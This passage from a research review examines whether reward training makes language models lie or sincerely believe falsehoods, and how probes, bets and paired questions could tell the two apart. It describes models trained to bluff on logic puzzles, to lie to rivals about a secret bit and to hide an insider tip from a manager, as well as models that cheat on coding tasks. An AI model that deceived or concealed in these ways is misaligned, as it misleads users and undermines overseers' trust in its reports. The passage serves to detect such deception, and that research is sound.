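Models that had collapsed only partly also provide some evidence against a shift in belief. In one run, the model gave the wrong answer on 65% of the goals that don't follow. The frozen probe was 87% accurate on that model, so even if all its mistakes were on goals that don't follow, it mislabelled at most about 26% of them. For many goals, then, the model wrote "it follows" while the probe still labelled them "doesn't follow". In another partly collapsed run, the figures were 51% and at most 20%. If a shifted belief had caused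 the false answers, the probe's labels should have moved at least as far as the answers. This isn't decisive, because later layers may apply a stricter cutoff of their own.

The probe was linear, was applied at one position, and covered only the logic puzzles. On harder puzzles, where it started out only 90% accurate, its AUROC in six collapsed models was between 0.90 and 0.95. Bottman and Oblomkov also did not check whether a collapsed model relied on "it follows" in any other task, which the working definition of belief requires.

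### Rotated directions

A frozen probe can also mislead when training rotates the direction it reads. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, found such a rotation in Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. The direction separated maths problems, which require reasoning, from trivia questions, which require recalling a fact, and was unrelated to truth.

Nabi used 200 prompts of each kind, matched roughly for length, and compared the model with a public version trained with GRPO on school maths problems. A probe fitted on either version separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly (AUROC 1.00), but the directions in the two versions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.45.

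Two probes can point in different directions just because many directions would separate 400 prompts in a space of 1,024 dimensions. But Nabi also compared the differences between averages, which don't depend on fitting a classifier, and got almost the same figure, so the representation probably did change. It is less clear how much of the change came from the reward, since Nabi did not carry out the training. The distinction was also easy to make, as a classifier given only the words of the prompts had an AUROC of 0.99.

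If truth directions rotated this far, a frozen probe might fail on a model that still represented the truth, and a researcher could mistake the failure for lost knowledge. Du and colleagues' results suggest that truth directions are more stable than this, at least in ordinary post-training. The scores from Bottman and Oblomkov's frozen probe also kept their order, which makes a large rotation unlikely in their models.

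### Confidence that the reward never asked for

Training can distort what a model states even when the reward favours accuracy. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of gene-editing experiments. The model gave the probability that switching off one gene would strongly affect a cell, and its reward was the logarithm of the probability it had given to the actual outcome. A model maximises this reward on average by stating the true probability.

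GRPO made the model badly overconfident. Calibration error, the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the outcome occurred, was 0.29 with GRPO and 0.04 with two other reinforcement learning methods. In a simulation with known probabilities, GRPO pushed every prediction to 1% or 99%, the lowest and highest values available.

Bereket and Leskovec traced the problem to a step in standard GRPO that divides each answer's advantage over its group by the spread of the group's scores. Suppose the true probability is 0.8, and half of the model's answers are 0.8 while the other half are 0.9. If the effect occurs, 0.9 scores 0.118 more than 0.8. If it doesn't, 0.9 scores 0.693 less. On average, 0.9 scores 0.044 less, as it should. But dividing by the spread makes the two gaps the same size, so training favors 0.9 because it scores higher four times out of five. When Bereket and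 Leskovec removed this step, the calibration error fell to 0.04.

The model could tell likely effects from unlikely ones almost as well as with the other methods (AUROC 0.69, against 0.72), and about the same share of its predictions fell on the right side of 50%. As in the collapsed puzzle models, the predicted probabilities shifted overall but mostly kept their order.

Bereket and Leskovec measured stated probabilities and did not look at activations, so the model may have become unjustifiably confident in its predictions or may only have learned to write extreme numbers. Either way, nobody had rewarded overconfidence as such. A false belief could in principle arise in the same way, from a detail of the training method that no developer chose for its effect on beliefs. Bottman and Oblomkov left the division out of their own training. They calculate that including it would lower the ratio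 at which their puzzle model starts to bluff from 1 to about 0.77, but they did not test this.

### Agreeing with users

Human raters often reward sycophancy, which means agreeing with users to please them. The most relevant evidence from inside a model comes from Pandey, who found that a Llama model kept its signal for users' errors after Meta revised its training. But that revision had made the model less sycophantic, so the finding doesn't show what happens to the signal when reward makes a model more sycophantic.

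Training against sycophancy can create new errors. Bottman and Oblomkov cite a study that tried to stop a model from agreeing too much by rewarding it for correct true-or-false verdicts. After training, the model called 51.5% of true statements false, up from 38.5%. These figures measure only the model's answers, so it may have learned to disagree more often without forming any new false beliefs.

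Taufeeque and colleagues studied models that learned to cheat on coding tasks. Probes refitted on the trained models could still distinguish cheating code from honest code, but probes for deception in general did much worse. The general probes may transfer badly to code, or the models may still represent what they did but no longer represent it as dishonest.

### How much room there was for a false belief

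The studies differ in what they trained and in where the model could find the truth:

| Study | Model size (billion weights) | What training rewarded | Where the truth was | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 7 and 8 | Satisfied customers | In the prompt, except for unlisted features | Claims moved away from stated beliefs |
| Du and colleagues | 7 and 8 | Ordinary assistant behaviour | In the model's general knowledge | Truth direction kept |
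| Bottman and Oblomkov (probes) | 3 | An unchecked claim | In the prompt, after some reasoning | Order kept, many cases past the cutoff |
| Nabi | 0.6 | Correct maths answers | Not measured | Direction rotated, information kept |
| Bereket and Leskovec | 4 | Accurate probabilities | Not in the prompt, learned from outcomes | Overconfident statements |

All of these models are small by the standards of late 2026, and a larger model's beliefs could be easier or harder to change. A larger model probably represents facts more firmly, but it can also write more persuasive arguments for a false answer and then learn from them.

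In the two studies that rewarded false claims, the model could mostly work out the truth from the prompt each time it answered, so it would be hard for training to make it lose track of the truth. It's also not obvious what lasting false belief these models could have formed. In Liang and colleagues' study, the products were called "Option A" and "Option B" and had new features in each conversation, so a false belief about Option A would have been useless in the next one.

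The puzzle training also gave the model almost no chance to learn anything false about a particular puzzle. Bottman and Oblomkov drew 64 prompts per step from about 4,700 puzzles, so in 100 steps the model saw each puzzle once or twice. Slocum and colleagues' models usually needed between 2,000 and 10,000 documents about a single claim before they believed it. The puzzle model wrote more than 50,000 answers in its 100 steps, but these had only a verdict in common, which gave it ample opportunity to learn a general lean towards "it follows".

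In Chalmers's terms, these experiments could distort a fresh judgement but could hardly create a false standing belief. They are therefore good evidence that a few dozen to a few hundred steps of reward training can make a small model write something different from what it can still work out. They provide little evidence about a chatbot that has no table to consult and is rewarded for months for making the same false claim about the same named phone.

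Liang and colleagues' unlisted features come closest to that situation, since the model had nothing to look up and false claims rose most. If the probability that the model gave to "yes, it has the feature" also rose for those products after training, its beliefs would have followed its sales claims where it had no data to constrain them. The overall index combines these cases with the ones where the table gave an answer, so it can't show whether this happened.

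## Tests that separate a lie from a sincerely held falsehood

If researchers reward a model for false answers and then find that a truth probe ranks its statements in the wrong order, the probe may have been tracking something other than truth from the start, as Jayabahu's game with allies and rivals shows. The wrong order is therefore not enough to conclude that the model no longer represents the truth or has come to believe the opposite.

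### When the truth and the required answer coincide

In this game, the model should tell an ally a secret bit, 0 or 1, and tell a rival the opposite. Each trial therefore has two labels, the true bit and the bit the model should report, which differ only on rival trials.

A truth probe fitted on ally trials alone is therefore identical to a probe for the required answer. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*.

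On rival trials, the truth label and the required-answer label are always opposite, so any pair a probe ranks correctly under one label is ranked wrongly under the other. The probe's two scores therefore sum to one whatever the activations contain, and a probe that scores 0.2 as a truth detector scores 0.8 as a detector of the required answer.

Jayabahu tested this on a version of Gemma-2-9B that reward training had taught to answer falsely on every rival trial. Each prompt assigned a new pair of letters to 0 and 1, so no letter stood for the same answer throughout. At the final layer, the probe fitted on ally trials averaged an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials across three training runs. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial, with the true bit as its label, scored 1.000 on the same activations.

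The ally probe still ranked rival trials correctly at layer 16 and collapsed only later in the 42-layer network, closer to the output. At the final layer, the ally and mixed probe directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.53, so the mixed probe was not just a flipped copy of the ally probe, which would have given −1.

Mixed fitting used about 700 trials and ally fitting about 350. Jayabahu did not compare them on equal numbers of trials, so some of the gain may come from the extra data. Mixed fitting also needs false answers that researchers have already identified, and a developer who hasn't yet caught a model lying may have none.

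Because the prompt states the bit, the probe could also be reading a leftover copy. Jayabahu checked this with prompts that made the model work the bit out. For example, a prompt might include the facts that queue P holds 74 items and queue Q holds 21, and the rule that the bit is 1 if P holds fewer. In Gemma, a mixed probe could read a stated bit by layer 4. It read the inferred bit no better than chance through layer 16, then perfectly from layer 24. This delay suggests that the probe was reading a bit the model had computed rather than a copied word.

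This model was instructed to lie, though, and it lied to rivals only 54.5% of the time and answered allies correctly only 73.3% of the time. Reward failed in three attempts to teach a model to lie selectively about a bit it had to infer, so the game has no example of a reward-trained model that lies reliably about something it inferred. A perfect probe score also doesn't show that the model believes the bit or uses it.

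### Frozen and refitted probes

A researcher who tests a model before and after training can keep the original probe or fit a new one. Jayabahu compared these choices without training the model, by giving 15 different instructions about rivals to Llama-3.1-8B. The instructions ranged from a hint that revealing the bit might be unwise to an absolute rule to lie.

A probe fitted on ally trials under one reference instruction and then frozen scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on rival trials under the other 14 instructions. Probes refitted on each instruction's own ally trials scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival trials. Under one instruction, both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials the frozen probe scored 0.986 and the refitted probe scored 0.080. Someone with only the refitted probe might have concluded that the new wording had reversed what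 the model held true.

A frozen probe isn't always better than a refitted one. When Jayabahu took mixed probes from the stated-bit game and applied them unchanged to inferred bits, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. The rotation Nabi found also varied by layer, with little change in the first layers and the most around the middle of the network, so a frozen probe could work in one layer and fail in another. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) tested how well models remembered which item went with which name, and found that the accuracy of frozen and refitted probes changed differently over post-training.

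A probe can also fail because it was trained on a different kind of falsehood from the one being tested. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on other kinds of truth had AUROCs near 0.5 on sycophantic lies in chat models. The same probes worked better in the models before post-training, though still below 0.75. The paper concludes that chat models do represent when they are being sycophantic, but differently from how they represent other kinds of truth. A probe trained on textbook facts might therefore fail on a chatbot that flatters its customers, even if the chatbot still represents which phones have 5G.

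Refitting has a further drawback when researchers suspect that a belief has reversed. If they refit a probe on the trained chatbot using each phone's true 5G status as the label, the fit will use whatever separates the two groups and set the sign to match the labels. The probe can then show that the information survives, but not that the chatbot has reversed it. To detect a reversal, researchers should refit the probe on true and false answers about something the reward never touched, such as screen size, and then apply it to 5G.

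### The shifted cutoff

Aliasing may help explain the shifted cutoff in Bottman and Oblomkov's bluffing models. Bottman and Oblomkov fitted the probe when the truth and verdict labels nearly always matched, so its scores could have shifted with the verdict even while it still ranked the puzzles mostly in the right order.

A probe that tracked only the final verdict would have an AUROC of 0.5 on a model that always answers "it follows". But a probe could also track how strongly the model leans towards that verdict. In a small example from Ravulapalli and Chadha, a model chooses between two options, and the truth *Z* is 0 or 1. It gives the first option a score of 0 and the second a score of *Z* − 2, which is either −2 or −1. The model always chooses the first option, but anyone who can see the second score can recover *Z* exactly.

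A model that had collapsed into bluffing could similarly be slightly less inclined towards "it follows" when the goal doesn't follow. A probe that detected this difference would still rank the puzzles well. The high AUROC therefore shows that the model still has information about the truth, but not whether it still represents the goal as underivable.

Two details fit the idea that the probe partly follows the answer. At layer 25, two layers before the one Bottman and Oblomkov chose, the frozen probe's AUROC in the collapsed models was 0.99 to 1.00, higher than at the chosen layer. In runs that ended honest, including those that had fallen and recovered, the probe classified 91% to 99.6% of puzzles correctly at its original cutoff. But a belief that shifted and then returned could produce the same recovery.

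A mixed probe could help separate these explanations. Before reward training, researchers could tell the starting model to give wrong verdicts on half the puzzles, fit a probe on all the puzzles to predict whether each goal actually follows, and freeze it. If the probe still scored goals that don't follow below its cutoff after the collapse, the model would probably be bluffing. If it scored them above the cutoff, a partly shifted belief would be more likely, provided the probe still classified unrelated statements correctly. If it misclassified those too, training might have raised every score by the same amount.

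### A later report and an earlier belief

Researchers could also ask the model what it believed. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) describes four mistakes people make when they infer deception from what a model writes, and tests each with Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B.

*Deferred commitment* means treating a later report as proof of an earlier choice or belief. Shkolnikov told the models to choose secretly from ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". At that point, every run had the same weights and text, and therefore the same internal state, so none could hold a secret choice of its own. When later asked what they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across the ten options. When the prompt instead said that the secret choice was option 8, the models gave that option about 99.9% of their answer probability.

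Once a model had produced a choice and Shkolnikov had added it to the conversation, later answers followed it about 99% of the time. Similarly, if a shop chatbot had just told a customer that a phone has 5G and researchers asked whether it had believed this, its answer might only follow from the "yes" already in the conversation. They could avoid that by asking in a copy of the conversation that ends before the claim.

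The argument is weaker against a belief held in the weights. The secret choice didn't exist because neither the weights nor the prompt singled out one option for a given run. If months of reward had given the chatbot a false belief about a particular phone, it would hold that belief at the start of every new conversation, and researchers could ask about the phone before the chatbot had claimed anything.

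*Selection misattribution* means assuming that a model preferred the answer it wrote. Because a model samples its words, it will sometimes write a false answer even when it gives the true one a higher probability. Shkolnikov showed the models a factual record, such as an equipment log, and asked yes-or-no questions about it. When the sampling settings allowed a false answer, about one in five sampled answers was false. Researchers should therefore check the probability of a "yes" as well as a single reply.

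*Utility misattribution* means assuming that a model prefers a falsehood because it will mislead someone. Shkolnikov tested this with a simulated trader who had acted on a secret tip and then had to report to a manager, Amy. When Amy didn't already know about the tip, the preference for concealing it was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen. These differences were 59 and 25 points with positively framed questions, but only 8 and 1 with negatively framed ones. Researchers could tell the shop chatbot that the customer has already read the phone's specifications. A chatbot that lies to mislead should then make the false claim less often, while a self-deceived one would have no reason to change its answer.

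*Emergence misattribution* means assuming that a model came up with a deceptive strategy by itself. In the same trading scenario, giving the models the strategy of hiding the tip raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen, compared with giving them only a goal and a reason to hide it. Shkolnikov couldn't rule out that the remaining concealment came from pretraining. In trained self-deception, it is also hard to tell where a false belief came from. Besides a copy from before the reward training, researchers would ideally test another copy that had the same amount of training without reward for the false claim.

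### Hard and easy versions of one question

Another way to look for a hidden belief is to ask an easier version of the question. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2025, presented at ICLR 2026) presents this method. It is based on a principle from psychology that people are more likely to reveal what they really believe when answering simple questions than demanding ones.

Wu and colleagues use puzzles that list who can contact whom. If Lucy can contact Brenda and Brenda can contact Brandon, then Lucy can contact Brandon. The model must say whether the first person in a chain of up to 80 people can contact the last. In some puzzles, one link is missing, so the answer is no. After the model answers, they ask it about two people who are closer together in the chain, on either side of the missing link.

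Their *deceptive behaviour score* is the chance that the model gets the long question wrong and the short one right. Their *deceptive intention score* compares accuracy on complete chains with accuracy on broken ones:

intention = log(accuracy on complete chains ÷ accuracy on broken chains)

The score is positive when the model tends to invent connections and negative when it tends to deny real ones. Wu and colleagues also ask the negated form of every question, such as whether Lucy *cannot* contact Brandon, and combine the results so that a bias toward answering "yes" cancels out.

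Wu and colleagues tested 16 models. Both scores generally rose as the chains grew longer. The behaviour score began to rise at chains of 20 people in stronger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but at only 5 in Microsoft's Phi-4. Models that scored higher on one measure also tended to score higher on the other. Wu and colleagues take high scores on both as strong evidence of deception, but accept that neither is enough by itself, since random guessing can raise the behaviour score and a consistent mistake can raise the intention score.

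An honest model could still score high on both intention and behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model loses track of a long chain 60% of the time and then assumes the chain is complete. It gets every complete chain right but only 40% of the broken ones, so its intention score is log(1/0.4), or about 0.92. If it gets 95% of the short questions right, its behaviour score is 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. If it instead guessed at random whenever it lost track, it would get 70% of both kinds of chain right, for an intention score of zero and a behaviour score of about 0.29. Using both scores therefore rules out a model that guesses at random, but not one that makes the same honest assumption every time.

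Shkolnikov objects that the short question shows only what the model favours after reading an easier question, and that the puzzles don't reward the model for misleading anyone. Another result from Wu and colleagues also points to difficulty as the cause. When they told two models that the user had a strong intuition that a path existed, the intention score moved towards inventing connections, but the behaviour score hardly changed.

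The method would also miss trained self-deception. A chatbot that sincerely held that a phone had 5G would give the false answer to both the hard and the easy question. Its behaviour score would be near zero, so Wu and colleagues would class it as hallucinating. A better test for self-deception would keep the difficulty the same and vary whether the model had been rewarded for a false answer. Researchers could ask two equally simple questions, one about 5G and one about a feature that never came up in training, and compare the answers with those of a copy of the model from before training.

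### Predictions for the 5G phone

Suppose a chatbot has sold a particular phone model for months and earned reward for saying the phone has 5G. Before the reward training, it knew without looking anything up that the phone lacks 5G. The researchers take away the product table, so the chatbot has to rely on its weights, and run five tests.

| Test | Truth retained, chatbot lies | Truth lost | Truth reversed, chatbot is self-deceived | Indifference to truth |
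|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-fit probe | Labels the phone "no 5G" | No reliable label | Labels the phone "5G" | Usually labels it "no 5G" |
| Remote tasks | Treats the phone as lacking 5G | Guesses from similar phones | Treats the phone as having 5G | Usually treats it as lacking 5G |
| Reward cue removed | Mostly stops the false claim | Guesses or admits doubt | Keeps making the claim | May keep saying yes, about any phone |
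| Costly choices | Bets against 5G | Avoids strong bets | Bets on 5G | Usually bets against 5G |
| Representation pushed to "no 5G" | Sales answer stays "yes" | Answers may shift | Other tasks become correct, and the sales answer may too | Sales answer stays "yes" |

The entries for indifference assume that the chatbot still represents the truth but ignores it in its sales talk. A chatbot that no longer represents the truth can also be indifferent to it, and the second column would then apply to most of the tests. The probe, the remote tasks and the bets mainly detect what the chatbot represents, so they can't separate lying from indifference. Removing the cue may separate them, especially if the researchers also ask about phones that obviously lack 5G, such as a 2012 model.

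Researchers would fit a mixed probe on other features of other phones, then apply it to the 5G claim and check its cutoff as well as its AUROC. If training had led the chatbot to represent every phone as having 5G, phones with and without it could get the same high score. The AUROC would then be 0.5, as it would be if the chatbot had lost track of which phones have 5G. The cutoff would distinguish the two cases, because in the first all the scores would be on the "5G" side.

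The result might also hold only while the chatbot plays the salesperson. Lampinen and colleagues found that probe readings could reverse when a model's role changed, so researchers should also run the probe outside a sales conversation.

**Remote tasks.** The researchers could give the chatbot tasks that don't obviously involve 5G, which is close to Slocum and colleagues' first measure of belief. For example, they could say that a network operator plans to switch off its 4G service and ask which customers will need a new phone. A self-deceived chatbot would leave this phone's owners off the list.

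A chatbot that had lost the truth might do the same because most recent phones have 5G, so the researchers should ask it about a similar phone that never came up in training. The test could also mislead because, as with the stock report, a lying chatbot could keep up the story, and a sincere belief might not have spread to this task.

The researchers could remove the reward cue by replacing the eager customer with a neutral clerk, or by telling the chatbot that its grader wants accuracy. If the chatbot stopped making a false 5G claim when told the grader wanted accuracy, it had probably been making the claim for the reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found that a model's beliefs about its grader affected its deception much more late in reinforcement learning than early on.

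But the belief could depend on the cue. Sutradhar and Roger deliberately tied belief to special tags in the prompt. In the reward stage, they also rewarded the model for answering like the original model when the tags were missing, empty or irrelevant. In the fine-tuning stage, with the learning rate they chose, belief without the tags stayed at the original model's level. If a customer's eagerness worked like a tag, a shop chatbot could believe the claim with customers and not elsewhere. The test can also make a lie look like a belief, since a lying chatbot may keep saying "yes" out of habit long after the reward has gone.

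A bet on a claim should make the chatbot lose something if the claim is false. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) builds several kinds of choice from one probability, *p*\*. The certain amount, such as a price or an insurance premium, is always 100, and the amount that depends on the event is 100/*p*\*. Accepting is worthwhile only if the chatbot gives the event a probability above *p*\*. The chatbot's belief is measured separately, as the average of five answers to a prompt that mentions no choices or payoffs.

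With *p*\* = 0.8, the researchers could offer a contract that costs 100 and pays 125 if the phone has 5G, and insurance that costs 100 and pays 125 if it doesn't. A chatbot that gave 5G a probability of 0.95 would value the contract at 118.75 and the insurance at 6.25, so it would buy only the contract. One that gave 5G a probability of 0.05 would buy only the insurance. At 0.5, each is worth 62.5, and the chatbot should refuse both. If it accepted both, the reason would probably just be a tendency to say yes.

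The amount a model bets on an answer can indicate how reliable that answer is. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), a pilot study with a fictional currency, models were right about 99% of the time when they bet 40,000 coins or more, and much less often when they placed tiny bets. Betting did not make them significantly more accurate. But fictional losses may influence a chatbot less than the reward it learned to seek, and a lying chatbot could bet heavily to make its lie more convincing.

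*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) offers a way to check whether a model's stated probability is the belief behind its choices. If it is, then among cases with the same stated probability, the choices should not help predict the truth. Suppose the chatbot gives each of 50 phones a 0.9 chance of having 5G but buys contracts mostly for those that have it. It must be using information that its stated probabilities leave out. But a chatbot that kept its bets consistent with its lies would pass this check.

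Bets are also a less reliable test for weak models. Smolin and Wilder found that in the best models, one stated probability recovered over 90% of the predictive power of a belief inferred from many answers, but it recovered much less in weaker models. Strange bets from the small models in the reward experiments might therefore show only that their choices are incoherent.

**Intervening on the representation.** In the last test, researchers change the chatbot's representation of the phone from "5G" to "no 5G". If the chatbot is self-deceived, its list for the 4G switch-off should become correct. Its sales answer might not change, because it may also have learned to please customers. In that case, the intervention would have turned a sincere falsehood into a lie. A chatbot that lies or is indifferent to the truth already represents the phone as lacking 5G, so the intervention should change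 little.

Jayabahu's steering experiments show how hard such a null result is to interpret. In a Gemma model instructed to lie, steering along the best truth direction, which came from the mixed probe, varied the share of truthful answers from 37% to 52% when the bit was 1. Steering along the ally probe's direction varied it from 16% to 93%, even though that probe was worse at detecting truth. In the reward-trained Gemma model, steering along the mixed direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. Removing a truth direction also left the answers unchanged, but a new probe could still read the bit perfectly, so the removal hadn't worked.

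A changed answer can also be misread. On inferred bits, pushing the activations in one direction made truthful answers more common when the bit was 1 and less common when it was 0. That could mean the model used that direction as its record of the truth, or only that the push made it more likely to answer "1". For the phone, the researchers should apply the same push to phones that really have 5G and look at tasks that need more than a yes or no answer. They should also check with a fresh probe that the push changed the representation.

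These five tests would miss a chatbot that has kept its beliefs about phones but learned to misread product tables for eager customers. Without the table, it would answer correctly, as a liar would with no reason to lie. The researchers would need to put the table back, copy the conversation after an eager customer's question but before the chatbot replies, and ask for the 4G list in that copy. If the list was wrong there but correct after a neutral clerk's question, the customer's eagerness had changed how the chatbot read the table.
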